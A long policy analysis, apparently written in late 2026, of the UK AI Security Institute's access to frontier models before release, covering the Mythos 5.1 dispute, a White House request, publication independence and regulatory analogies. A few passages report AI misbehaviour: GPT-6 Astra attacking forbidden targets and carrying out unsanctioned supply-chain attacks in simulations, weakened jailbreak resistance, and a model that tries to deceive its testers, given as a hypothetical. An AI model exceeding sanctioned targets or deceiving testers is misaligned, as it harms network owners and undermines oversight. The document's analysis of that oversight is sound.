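Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September. It offered the model only to approved members of Project Glasswing, a group it had formed after the first Mythos model. In its announcement, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to add international partners as quickly as possible.

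The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI the model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it. Unnamed British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The Cabinet Office responded by pointing to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had just tested before its release on 3 September.

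Later that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1, as Kelly reported. The letter confirms that AISI did not have the model at launch. De Zoete presented this as a rule for all foreign organisations, not a refusal aimed at AISI, and did not explain who made the rule.

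De Zoete also defended AISI's method. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted him as writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". His claim was more modest than Narayan's in August of early access to almost every Western frontier model. If AISI sees each big advance from at least one company, it can still warn the government about what AI can now do, but it cannot say whether the safeguards on a model it never received will work.

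### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Politico cited two anonymous sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

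The report is credible because it has sources in both governments. Its account of the purpose relies on the senior American official, who said the White House wanted time to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. "Because they're American companies," the official said, "and this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out."

If that was the policy, it allowed some foreign testing before release, because AISI had tested Astra. Perhaps American agencies finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time, or the White House made its request only after AISI had started. The published accounts do not date the request, so it is also uncertain whether it explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, which fits the timing, but Anthropic may have decided on its own to begin with American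 customers.

It is also unclear how many models AISI lacked access to. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly connected the request to these launches, but neither company confirmed withholding the models from AISI. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that a named official has acknowledged AISI did not have.

### The reversal and Narayan's speech

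The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the newspaper credited lobbying by Narayan and wrote that AISI again had access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reuters was more cautious, reporting in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that developers could now share models with AISI without running afoul of the administration. Trump's representatives and the two companies Reuters contacted did not immediately respond.

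Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer. Forty days passed between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and the Telegraph's report.

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said the government had worked with the Americans and the developers for several weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him mentioning talks at the UN in New York and a gathering of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

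The Indian Express pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The government's talk of "retaining" access is also consistent with it having lost none. When reporters asked about access, Narayan predicted that AISI "will be able to test the latest generation of models" and said he was very confident of this.

The only model he named was Google's, but Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His speech is therefore good evidence that Google was cooperating but weak evidence that the other two companies had resumed. It also does not establish that AISI saw Gemini 4 Argon before anyone else outside Google. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Google was already rolling the model out to selected cyber defenders. AISI may have started testing before those defenders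 got access, or up to 11 days after Kovacs's report, which would still have been before the general public got access. When a company releases a model in stages, a minister can truthfully describe either case as testing before release.

### What AISI has received since

The best public evidence that access returned is AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December. The model is a successor to one AISI had tested before September. AISI tested it with the safeguards disabled, so OpenAI must have cooperated, probably after the White House changed its mind. AISI did not make clear whether it had the model before release.

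The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. On 23 October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported new AISI experiments that replayed the July incident in simulations with Mythos 5. Anthropic had therefore let AISI keep using the model for at least part of the time since July. But Mythos 5 was the older model, which AISI already had before the dispute.

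Whether AISI received Mythos 5.1 is still unknown. The Telegraph wrote of *unreleased* models, which might not include Mythos 5.1, since American organisations had been using it since 1 September. Narayan didn't mention the model on 12 October. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the simulation that GPT-6.2 Astra solved, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A new Anthropic model in those results would be the first solid sign that AISI had regained access to the company's latest work.

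The government responded to the autumn's events by promising AISI an additional £120 million on 24 October, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. It did not give AISI a right of access. Less than four weeks later, the Commons committee called for a law.

### A model offered only to American organisations

Supporters of statutory access can point out that a government that was not a party to AISI's agreements interrupted them with a request, and that neither Parliament nor the public learned of it until someone talked to a reporter. On 4 September, three days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The chair's letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), raised the July break-in at Hugging Face but not the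 model that AISI had missed that week.

Supporters of the trusted-partner view can answer that Britain got its access back within weeks by talking to people, and that a British statute could not have forced American companies to defy their own government. Both sides are making claims about what would have happened under a different law, so it helps to look at particular models.

Mythos 5.1 is a difficult case for supporters of a statute. Anthropic did not offer it in Britain, so a law that made testing a condition of sale would not have applied to it. Parliament could write a wider law that covers every frontier model from any company that does business in Britain. Anthropic does, so it would have had something to lose by disobeying.

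Anthropic's choice would then have depended on whether Washington was prepared to issue an order rather than a request. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, but Politico and Reuters both described a request. A duty under British law would have given Anthropic a respectable reason to turn down a request, but refusing an export order would have risked penalties at home. The Commerce Department had issued such an order in June over one reported flaw, so Anthropic had good reason to think it would do so again.

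An order against British testers might have been harder to defend in court. One of the two legal grounds the department gave in June concerns the risk that technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That ground does not obviously apply to AISI, but the other is much broader and covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Even if Anthropic had challenged an order and won, AISI would probably have waited more than 40 days for the model.

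The broadest plausible British law would therefore have given the government access to Mythos 5.1 only if the White House had been bluffing. The voluntary arrangement did not provide access at launch either. In this case, supporters of the trusted-partner view can claim at most that a law would have done no better.

A modest legal duty to disclose might still have helped. Parliament could require developers to tell AISI and a parliamentary committee whenever they withhold a frontier model from testing, and to give the reason unless another government forbids disclosing it. A company could comply without revealing anything the US government wanted to protect. With such a rule, Byrne's committee would have had the basic facts in the first days of September.

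### A model about to go on sale in Britain

A law would help much more when a company wants British customers. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI plans to launch a model in Britain on the 22nd of a month, and the White House asks it to wait for an American review that ends on the 15th. Under a voluntary agreement, AISI has the remaining seven days to test the model. It can't finish some of its tests in that time, and the launch goes ahead. If the law required 14 days of testing before any sale in Britain, OpenAI would have to move the British launch to the 29th.

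The American review takes the same time in both versions. Under the voluntary agreement AISI loses a week of testing, while under the law OpenAI loses a week of British sales. The law would therefore give OpenAI a reason to press the White House for a quicker review or for permission to let both governments test at once. OpenAI could also comply with both governments by waiting.

With the delay, attackers abroad could use the model from the 22nd, a week before British companies could use it to find holes in their own software. If the American review dragged on, Britain might wait for months. AISI's American counterpart has a much smaller budget, so a long queue is possible, though other US agencies may do much of the reviewing. Ministers would need a power to waive the testing period, and a company waiting to launch would lobby them to use it.

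Supporters of the trusted-partner view have a weaker answer here than they had on Mythos 5.1. They can say that AISI would get the model early anyway because the relationship is good, but the September request reportedly stopped the companies from sharing models whatever they thought of AISI. A good relationship with OpenAI does not give AISI more than seven days if the White House uses up the days before them.

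### Why the access came back

The trusted-partner view depends on AISI's relationships having brought the models back, and the public evidence for that is limited. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, and Narayan credited "conversations", but a minister announcing good news is not a neutral source. Politico described a hold that would last only until the Americans had finished their own review, so some of the access might have returned by mid-October without Narayan's lobbying.

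If lobbying did work, it was the British government lobbying the American one, so its success is little evidence of whether a developer's staff are more open with AISI because it can't punish them. British diplomats and ministers could have made the same calls to Washington even if Parliament had passed a law the year before.

A law might have made those calls go worse. Trump wrote on social media in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported. His officials might have treated a British claim on American models as hostile. But they might also have bargained over it, with Britain agreeing to wait for American reviews in return for a guaranteed period of access afterwards. Without a law, ministers could offer the Americans AISI's considerable expertise, but had no demand of their own to give up.

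The White House's method gives some support to the case for statutory access. On most accounts it only asked the companies to hold their models back, and Anthropic, at least, seems to have done so. Three months earlier, Anthropic had seen what the Commerce Department could do to its business with one letter. Supporters of a British statutory power expect companies to cooperate in much the same way, partly because the government could insist. Britain's power would be weaker, since it can close only its own market to these companies.

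Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow, partly through Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which several other countries' institutes already use. They also want it to do more research on problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents, where an institute that belongs to neither the United States nor China could act as an honest broker. AISI could do much of this work even if Washington cut off its early access again, but it would still have to wait for a model's release to find out whether its safeguards worked.

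## Whether a partner can publish and act on what it finds

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can do little with a finding except tell people about it, and it normally tells the developer first. In a 2024 account of its methods, AISI wrote that it needs enough time before a model's release to test the model, check the results and report them to the developer.

AISI drafts much of its report before the model arrives, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. Its research directors and outside advisers comment on the draft. This should make it harder for a developer to persuade AISI to switch to a gentler question once the results are in.

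Developers do not necessarily get every detail of AISI's tests and findings. A company that kept a record of AISI's exact questions could train its next model to answer them, even by accident. AISI therefore wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, and it was still working out how much of its method to share. It was also deciding how to handle findings related to national security. A developer might learn that its model had a weakness in biology, for example, without learning everything AISI knew about how a terrorist could exploit it.

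The 2024 account contains no procedure for resolving disagreements. If AISI thinks a safeguard is too weak and the developer thinks it is good enough, the developer decides. AISI hoped to agree thresholds with developers in advance, so that a particular test result would commit a company to particular precautions, but it had not yet done so.

Two years later OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, according to the model's system card, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI itself had set the threshold, decided that the model had crossed it, and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

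### Who decides what the public sees

A developer might have the right to correct errors in a draft of a critical AISI report, to delay the report, or to veto it. Corrections would probably improve the report. If the developer delayed it by 60 days, many customers would build the model into their products before it appeared. Outsiders cannot tell which of these rights, if any, developers have, because the terms on which they give AISI access are secret and AISI's published account of its methods does not mention developer review.

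Some secrecy is sensible. If the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a working jailbreak before the developer had blocked it, attackers could use it the same day. AISI's published research agenda also omits details of its work on dual-use science, which could help people make weapons as well as medicines. But when AISI publishes no report on a model, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing, found something too dangerous to publish, or withheld its findings because the company objected.

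AISI has also published important results after the models had launched. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release but published its report 25 days after release. It published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A bank deciding on launch day whether to adopt either model could read OpenAI's system card but not AISI's report. AISI may have needed the time to check its work, or OpenAI may have asked it to wait.

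A developer decides how much to include in its system card about outside tests. Google, for instance, mentioned external testers in its document on Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them. AISI can avoid relying on the system card by publishing its own report, as it did with a technical paper on GPT-6 Astra.

AISI can also report on the industry as a whole. In its December 2025 trends report, covered in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI wrote that differences in the strength of safeguards usually depended on how much effort and money a company had put into them. That is a pointed finding for a partner to publish, but Transformer's article did not name the companies that had spent too little, information a customer choosing between two models would need.

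### Fixes, delays and releases

The clearest effect of AISI's findings has been to get developers to fix flaws. OpenAI reportedly fixed the flaws AISI found in GPT-5 before launch, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in 2025 after British and American government testers attacked them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual report for 2025–26, write that AISI has identified "dozens of vulnerabilities" in models before deployment, but they do not say how many were fixed.

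Developers have good reason to welcome this kind of finding, because they can usually patch a classifier and still launch a better product on time. Following advice not to release the model would set them back much more. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining, the first main stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public two weeks earlier, so it had new investors to answer to.

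Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed releasing a model. Neither delay is known to have followed advice from AISI. Some of the pressure evidently came from inside the companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that Amodei confirmed some of that reporting.

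No developer is publicly known to have delayed or cancelled a release because AISI advised it to. AISI may have given such advice in private, or it may never have given it. AISI does not certify models as safe. It could still call a model plainly unsafe, but it has not publicly done so before any model's launch.

Developers have, however, released models in which AISI had found something worrying. In AISI's pre-release tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than its predecessors, and OpenAI released it anyway. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block this kind of activity, which gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. Customers got a model with the same tendency, but with classifiers to catch it. AISI has not said publicly whether it thought the classifiers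 were sufficient.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the simulated network that the model broke into, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. According to TRT Haber, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the version on sale had stricter protections against dangerous hacking requests.

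But OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that its new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. It changed which high-risk requests they would refuse, but thezvi judged that this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI was therefore relying on safeguards to contain models that were better at hacking, even though one of those safeguards had weakened.

In its reply, OpenAI describes the version AISI tested but does not say when AISI finished. If OpenAI had the results before the launch, it considered them and decided its safeguards were adequate. If not, AISI reported too late to influence the launch. The published record does not show which happened, or whether AISI objected.

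In response to an AISI report, the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that in any other industry, a key product that failed key safety tests would be recalled, and future versions would be significantly delayed. The comparison is a little unfair to developers. If AISI can find a jailbreak for every system it tests, a rule against releasing models with known jailbreaks would block every release, even of models that take an expert many hours to break. Someone has to decide how much resistance to jailbreaks is enough, and in Britain the developer makes that decision.

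### Reasons to stay on good terms

AISI's researchers do not work for the companies whose models they test. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes them as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. As civil servants, they avoid the most obvious conflict because their salaries do not depend on OpenAI's sales, but the government has other interests in these companies.

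In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported that the government's new Sovereign AI unit had arranged the agreement. The agreement committed both sides to realising the technology's opportunities, with a continued focus on responsible development. In his statement, Amodei said he hoped that Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, would help government agencies improve public services, and he promised to keep working closely with AISI.

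The government said at the time that it wanted more agreements with leading AI companies as a key part of its plan for economic growth. By March 2026 it had memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The same ministers were therefore seeking these companies' investment, buying or trying out their products, and responsible for the body that tests their models. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the government's work on AI risks was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with those companies.

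No published evidence shows a minister softening an AISI report to protect one of these agreements. The agreements may still make ministers slower to complain publicly about late access. They could also help AISI, because a company that wants government contracts has a reason to treat the government's testers well.

AISI needs developers to keep sending it new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, which weakens AISI's position. A developer annoyed by a harsh report could take its next model to a friendlier tester and still tell customers that outsiders had examined it.

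Staff movement between government and industry is another possible source of pressure. Several senior people came to AISI from developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that government salaries are lower than private ones, so researchers have a financial reason to move the other way. Somebody hoping for a job at OpenAI might avoid embarrassing the company. But companies hire security researchers for their skill at finding flaws, and breaking OpenAI's model would be one of the best ways to demonstrate that skill.

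There is little public evidence about where AISI's own staff go when they leave. In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, the chair of the Commons science committee expressed concern that Matt Clifford had been appointed to a global lobbying role. Clifford was a former AI adviser to the prime minister and also chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. His case shows that people close to British AI policy can move into lobbying, but it isn't evidence about AISI's testers. A yearly count of how many testers join developers, and how soon after testing those developers' models, would be more useful.

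### The unfavourable results

Defenders of the partnership have a good reply, which is that AISI has published results that must have been unwelcome to its partners. Their best example is the report on GPT-6 Astra. AISI named the model and published results on hacking tasks that were much worse than OpenAI's own tests had suggested, and OpenAI still provided GPT-6.2 Astra afterwards. A developer with a veto over bad news would probably have used it on that report, which suggests that OpenAI had no veto, though it may have had one and chosen not to use it.

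The results on GPT-6.2 Astra itself are weaker evidence of independence. They were alarming for anyone who runs a company network, and the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warned that they did not reflect performance with the safeguards on. But a developer can tolerate a report that its product is extremely capable and that the version without safeguards is not for sale, and some customers would see such a report as a reason to buy. The same is true of AISI's finding in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks.

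The trends report criticized every company's safeguards, so it did not single any of them out. When the UK government announced the report, it said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations.

AISI has therefore shown that it can contradict a partner about how a model behaves. It did not publicly advise against a release in any of these examples, which would harm a partner much more. The best test of its independence would be reports it wrote but never published, which outsiders cannot examine.

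### The letter of 29 November

AISI can be blunter with ministers than it usually is in public. On 29 November 2026 its director and its director of research wrote a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, which is on AISI's website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Their main conclusion was that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). They believed this but said they remained "highly uncertain".

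They were more definite about safeguards, writing that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI's partners were then training such systems, but fear of offending them evidently did not stop AISI from giving the prime minister this warning.

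The letter also had an effect. The day after AISI's directors wrote it, Burnham quoted it to the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites the journalist Tom Ough's view that Burnham became seriously concerned about AI only after the letter and the cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack had cut off online benefits services days earlier, so the letter was not the only influence. TRT Haber reported that AISI had also given Burnham its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra before publishing them.

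The public saw the letter because Burnham asked AISI to publish it. AISI is part of the government, so a prime minister who disliked the letter could presumably have kept it private. AISI therefore depends on ministers as well as developers when it wants to publish something unwelcome.

In a September 2026 letter on the UK Parliament website, the Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away.

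The warning to Burnham was about the industry in general. Press accounts of the letter mention no request for legal powers and no advice against a particular release. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, illustrates how much AISI must take on trust. It reports the letter's warning alongside Anthropic's claim that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, and points out that nobody has independently audited the number. The directors wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. Developers would see that evidence first, and AISI would have to wait for them to share it.

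Burnham responded by asking the companies to be transparent and to work with AISI. According to 10 Downing Street, he also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. Downing Street announced no deadline for the companies to respond and no penalty for ignoring him. Stuart Harvey, a technology executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, thought developers were unlikely to open up voluntarily and wanted Britain to consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

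The companies' public replies were friendly. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", Ya Libnan reported. Amodei published an essay the same day asking the US Congress for much more than Burnham had asked of him, including mandatory risk assessments, evaluators embedded in the companies, and government authority to block training or releases. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

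David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers could absorb the costs and start-ups could not. Amodei may well have had that advantage over start-ups in mind. He was also addressing the US government, and a company that accepts a power to block releases in the United States might still resist one in the UK. But his request makes it harder for British ministers to argue that Anthropic would stop cooperating if they asked Parliament for a power to test its models.

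## Whether legal powers would make developers less open

Parliament could give testers a legal right of access while keeping the existing cooperation. That would be an improvement unless the power made developers tell AISI less, which the trusted-partner view implies would happen.

No country has had both voluntary access to AI models and legal powers over their developers for long enough to show whether such powers make developers less open. But regulators of factories, airlines, hospitals and banks have spent decades trying to learn about dangers that people would rather not disclose. Since August 2026 the European Union has also had legal powers over the developers whose models AISI tests.

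### A sanction held in reserve

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, argues that cooperation works best when a sanction stands behind it. Ayres and Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the bottom, through persuasion. If a company ignores them, they send a warning, then impose a fine, then prosecute, and finally suspend or revoke the company's licence. If the company starts to cooperate, they move back down. Few companies reach the top, but they all know they could, so they have a reason to settle early.

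Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to begin with persuasion because it is cheap and because punishing a well-meaning company can lead it to resist. They therefore shared the worry behind the trusted-partner view, but they concluded that regulators should still have legal powers and hold them in reserve.

AISI can use persuasion and public complaint, the measures at the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, but has very little above them. If these fail, the next step is a new Act, which would take many months and bind every developer, including those that had cooperated. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator with only one drastic sanction was in a weak position, because everyone knows it will not use that sanction over something small. Ministers' threat to legislate has this weakness, and so would a statute whose only remedy was to ban a model. A more useful law would have smaller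 steps, such as a published notice that a developer had supplied a model late, then a fine, then a short delay to the launch.

The theory works less well for candour, because a regulator can only respond to something it notices. AISI knows when a developer has not provided a model, but not when a developer's scientist has kept quiet about an odd result.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

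In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper that helps explain when a company will reveal bad news without being legally required to. In an invented example, AISI has tested five developers' safeguards, which scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer can prove its score or keep quiet.

If all five developers keep quiet, customers assume that each has the average score, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 therefore gain by publishing. Customers then know that the other three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes as well. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. Customers can then work out that the last developer scored 20, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

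This works only if customers know that AISI tested all five. Suppose instead that there are many models, with scores spread evenly over the same five values, and that AISI tests half of them without saying which. A developer that publishes nothing may then have no score to publish, so customers would expect its model to score about 51. Developers with scores of 20 or 40 therefore do better by not publishing, and only the higher scores come out.

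Ministers have put Britain in much the same position by not saying which models AISI can test. If AISI announced after each launch whether it had asked for the model and when it received access, developers would start to face consequences for refusing. Ministers could try to write these announcements into the voluntary agreements, and a statute would matter if developers would not agree to them.

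Grossman and Milgrom's condition also explains why candour is harder to secure than access. Outsiders can find out that a model exists, but not that an engineer saw something strange halfway through training, so nobody counts her silence against the company. A legal duty to report such things would change little unless the information might come out another way, for example through a whistleblower or an inspector with a right to read the company's files.

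### Confessions under American environmental law

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy under which it can reduce or waive penalties for a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. The EPA can offer this bargain because it has the power to impose penalties, which AISI lacks.

For *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel used data on the policy to study which facilities reported themselves. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution over what they disclosed. If the existence of legal powers were enough to make companies less open, the facilities that had recently faced enforcement should have been the least likely to report themselves.

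*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased self-reporting, and suggested that agencies like the EPA could do relatively little to encourage it. The study compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking environmental law in the same period.

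The choice of control group may explain part of the disagreement. Regulators had caught every company in it and had presumably inspected many of them, so the comparison could miss an effect that would appear in a comparison with companies that had never been inspected. The trusted-partner view also predicts a decrease, and the finding was only that there was no increase. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a new power would make developers more forthcoming.

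The same study's more worrying finding for supporters of a statute was that companies were likely to use the policy to disclose breaches of reporting rules, such as missing paperwork, rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) had similarly found that the typical self-reported violation was minor compared with those the EPA detected itself. The equivalent for AI would be a developer that promptly reported a late form but did not disclose that a model had tried to deceive its testers.

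Pfaff and Sanchirico also explained why a company might prefer not to look for problems. An internal investigation can make a regulator more likely to find out about a problem, or the company may think it does, for instance because a disgruntled employee could report the findings. Similarly, a developer that had to hand over all its test results might run fewer tests that could reveal problems, or write less down. This risk does not depend on how anyone feels about AISI, so giving the powers to a separate regulator would not remove it. Parliament could reduce it by making certain tests compulsory, as the EU has done for the most powerful models.

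Companies that reported themselves seem to have been sincere. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from these companies, which went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. But the 2008 working version found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean records, not among those with more problematic histories. A regulator would therefore have been wrong to relax its scrutiny of every facility that reported itself, because those with problematic histories most needed watching.

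Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined when companies keep such promises, using data on American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Close scrutiny with few open threats is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite had recommended. The finding gives some support to each side of the British argument.

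The comparison with AI has limits. The EPA oversees a very large number of facilities, so researchers can look for patterns, while AISI deals with a handful of developers. Environmental law also defines what counts as a violation, so a company usually knows when it has something to report, whereas a strange result in a model's training may not break any rule.

### Pilots, hacked companies and hospital staff

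American aviation offers better evidence on whether people confide more in a body that has no legal powers over them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, set up a scheme for reporting mistakes and near misses. It soon concluded that people would report more to a third party, and in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it passes anything on. The FAA is not allowed to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has received more than two million reports.

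This supports the premise about candour, but the FAA kept all its powers when NASA took over, and pilots write to NASA partly because doing so protects them from the FAA. The case therefore suggests that a tester without powers can work well alongside a regulator that has them, and it is not evidence against having a regulator.

Confidentiality would also be harder to arrange for AI. NASA can remove the name from a report about a missed altitude, and thousands of pilots might have written it. If an engineer told AISI about an odd result in a frontier model, the report could concern perhaps five companies, and her employer would quickly guess who had reported it. She might also be revealing a trade secret, which a pilot who reports her own mistake usually isn't.

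The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that helps organisations recover from cyber-attacks, resembles AISI more closely. It has technical experts and links to the intelligence services, its help is free, and it does not regulate the organisations it helps. The Information Commissioner can fine companies for losing personal data, but under a 2023 agreement with him, the NCSC will not pass on what a victim told it in confidence unless the victim consents. The Commissioner may also reduce the penalty for a victim that worked with the NCSC. In the year to August 2025, the NCSC helped with 429 incidents and classed 204 of them as nationally significant.

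Those numbers show that many victims will call a body that cannot punish them, but not how many victims never called. In 2023 the NCSC and the Commissioner's office said jointly that they were increasingly worried about the attacks they never heard of. But the government has not relied only on voluntary reports. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as ministers introduced it in November 2025, would require operators of essential services to report serious incidents to their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours. The government evidently thinks the NCSC can receive compulsory reports and still be trusted to help.

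A hacked company, though, is usually desperate for help with harm that someone else caused. A developer with a worrying result on an unreleased model has no emergency yet, and the problem is in its own product.

A law can compel people to answer questions and also protect their candour, as the one governing England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body does. The body investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. Its predecessor began work in 2017 without statutory powers. Since October 2023, the Health and Care Act 2022 has allowed investigators to enter premises, take documents and require people to answer questions. The Act also makes it an offence to disclose what staff tell them, with narrow exceptions, and anyone else who wants the material generally has to persuade the High Court that justice requires it.

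An AISI researcher can promise an engineer discretion, but only Parliament can guarantee that no court, minister or future regulator will ever obtain the researcher's notes. Parliament could give AISI this protection without giving it the power to demand models, an option that neither side of the British debate has emphasised.

It is hard to measure whether hospital staff now speak more freely, and the protection may not last in its present form. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. Staff would then have to trust investigators not to share what they hear with colleagues who regulate the hospital. The comparison with model testing is also imperfect, because the investigators arrive after something has gone wrong and hospitals have few commercial secrets to protect.

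### Bank supervisors, who have both

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises British banks, can demand documents from a bank, order a review by an outside expert at the bank's expense, impose fines and restrict what the bank does. Its supervisors are also in regular contact with the largest banks and see their plans and problems long before the public does.

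Under the general duty of candour in the PRA's rules, a bank must deal with its regulators openly and cooperatively and tell the PRA anything about itself that the PRA would reasonably expect to know. The bank has to work out what matters, and the PRA can penalise it for withholding something important. This is one answer to the objection that Parliament cannot write a useful duty because nobody knows in advance what to ask for.

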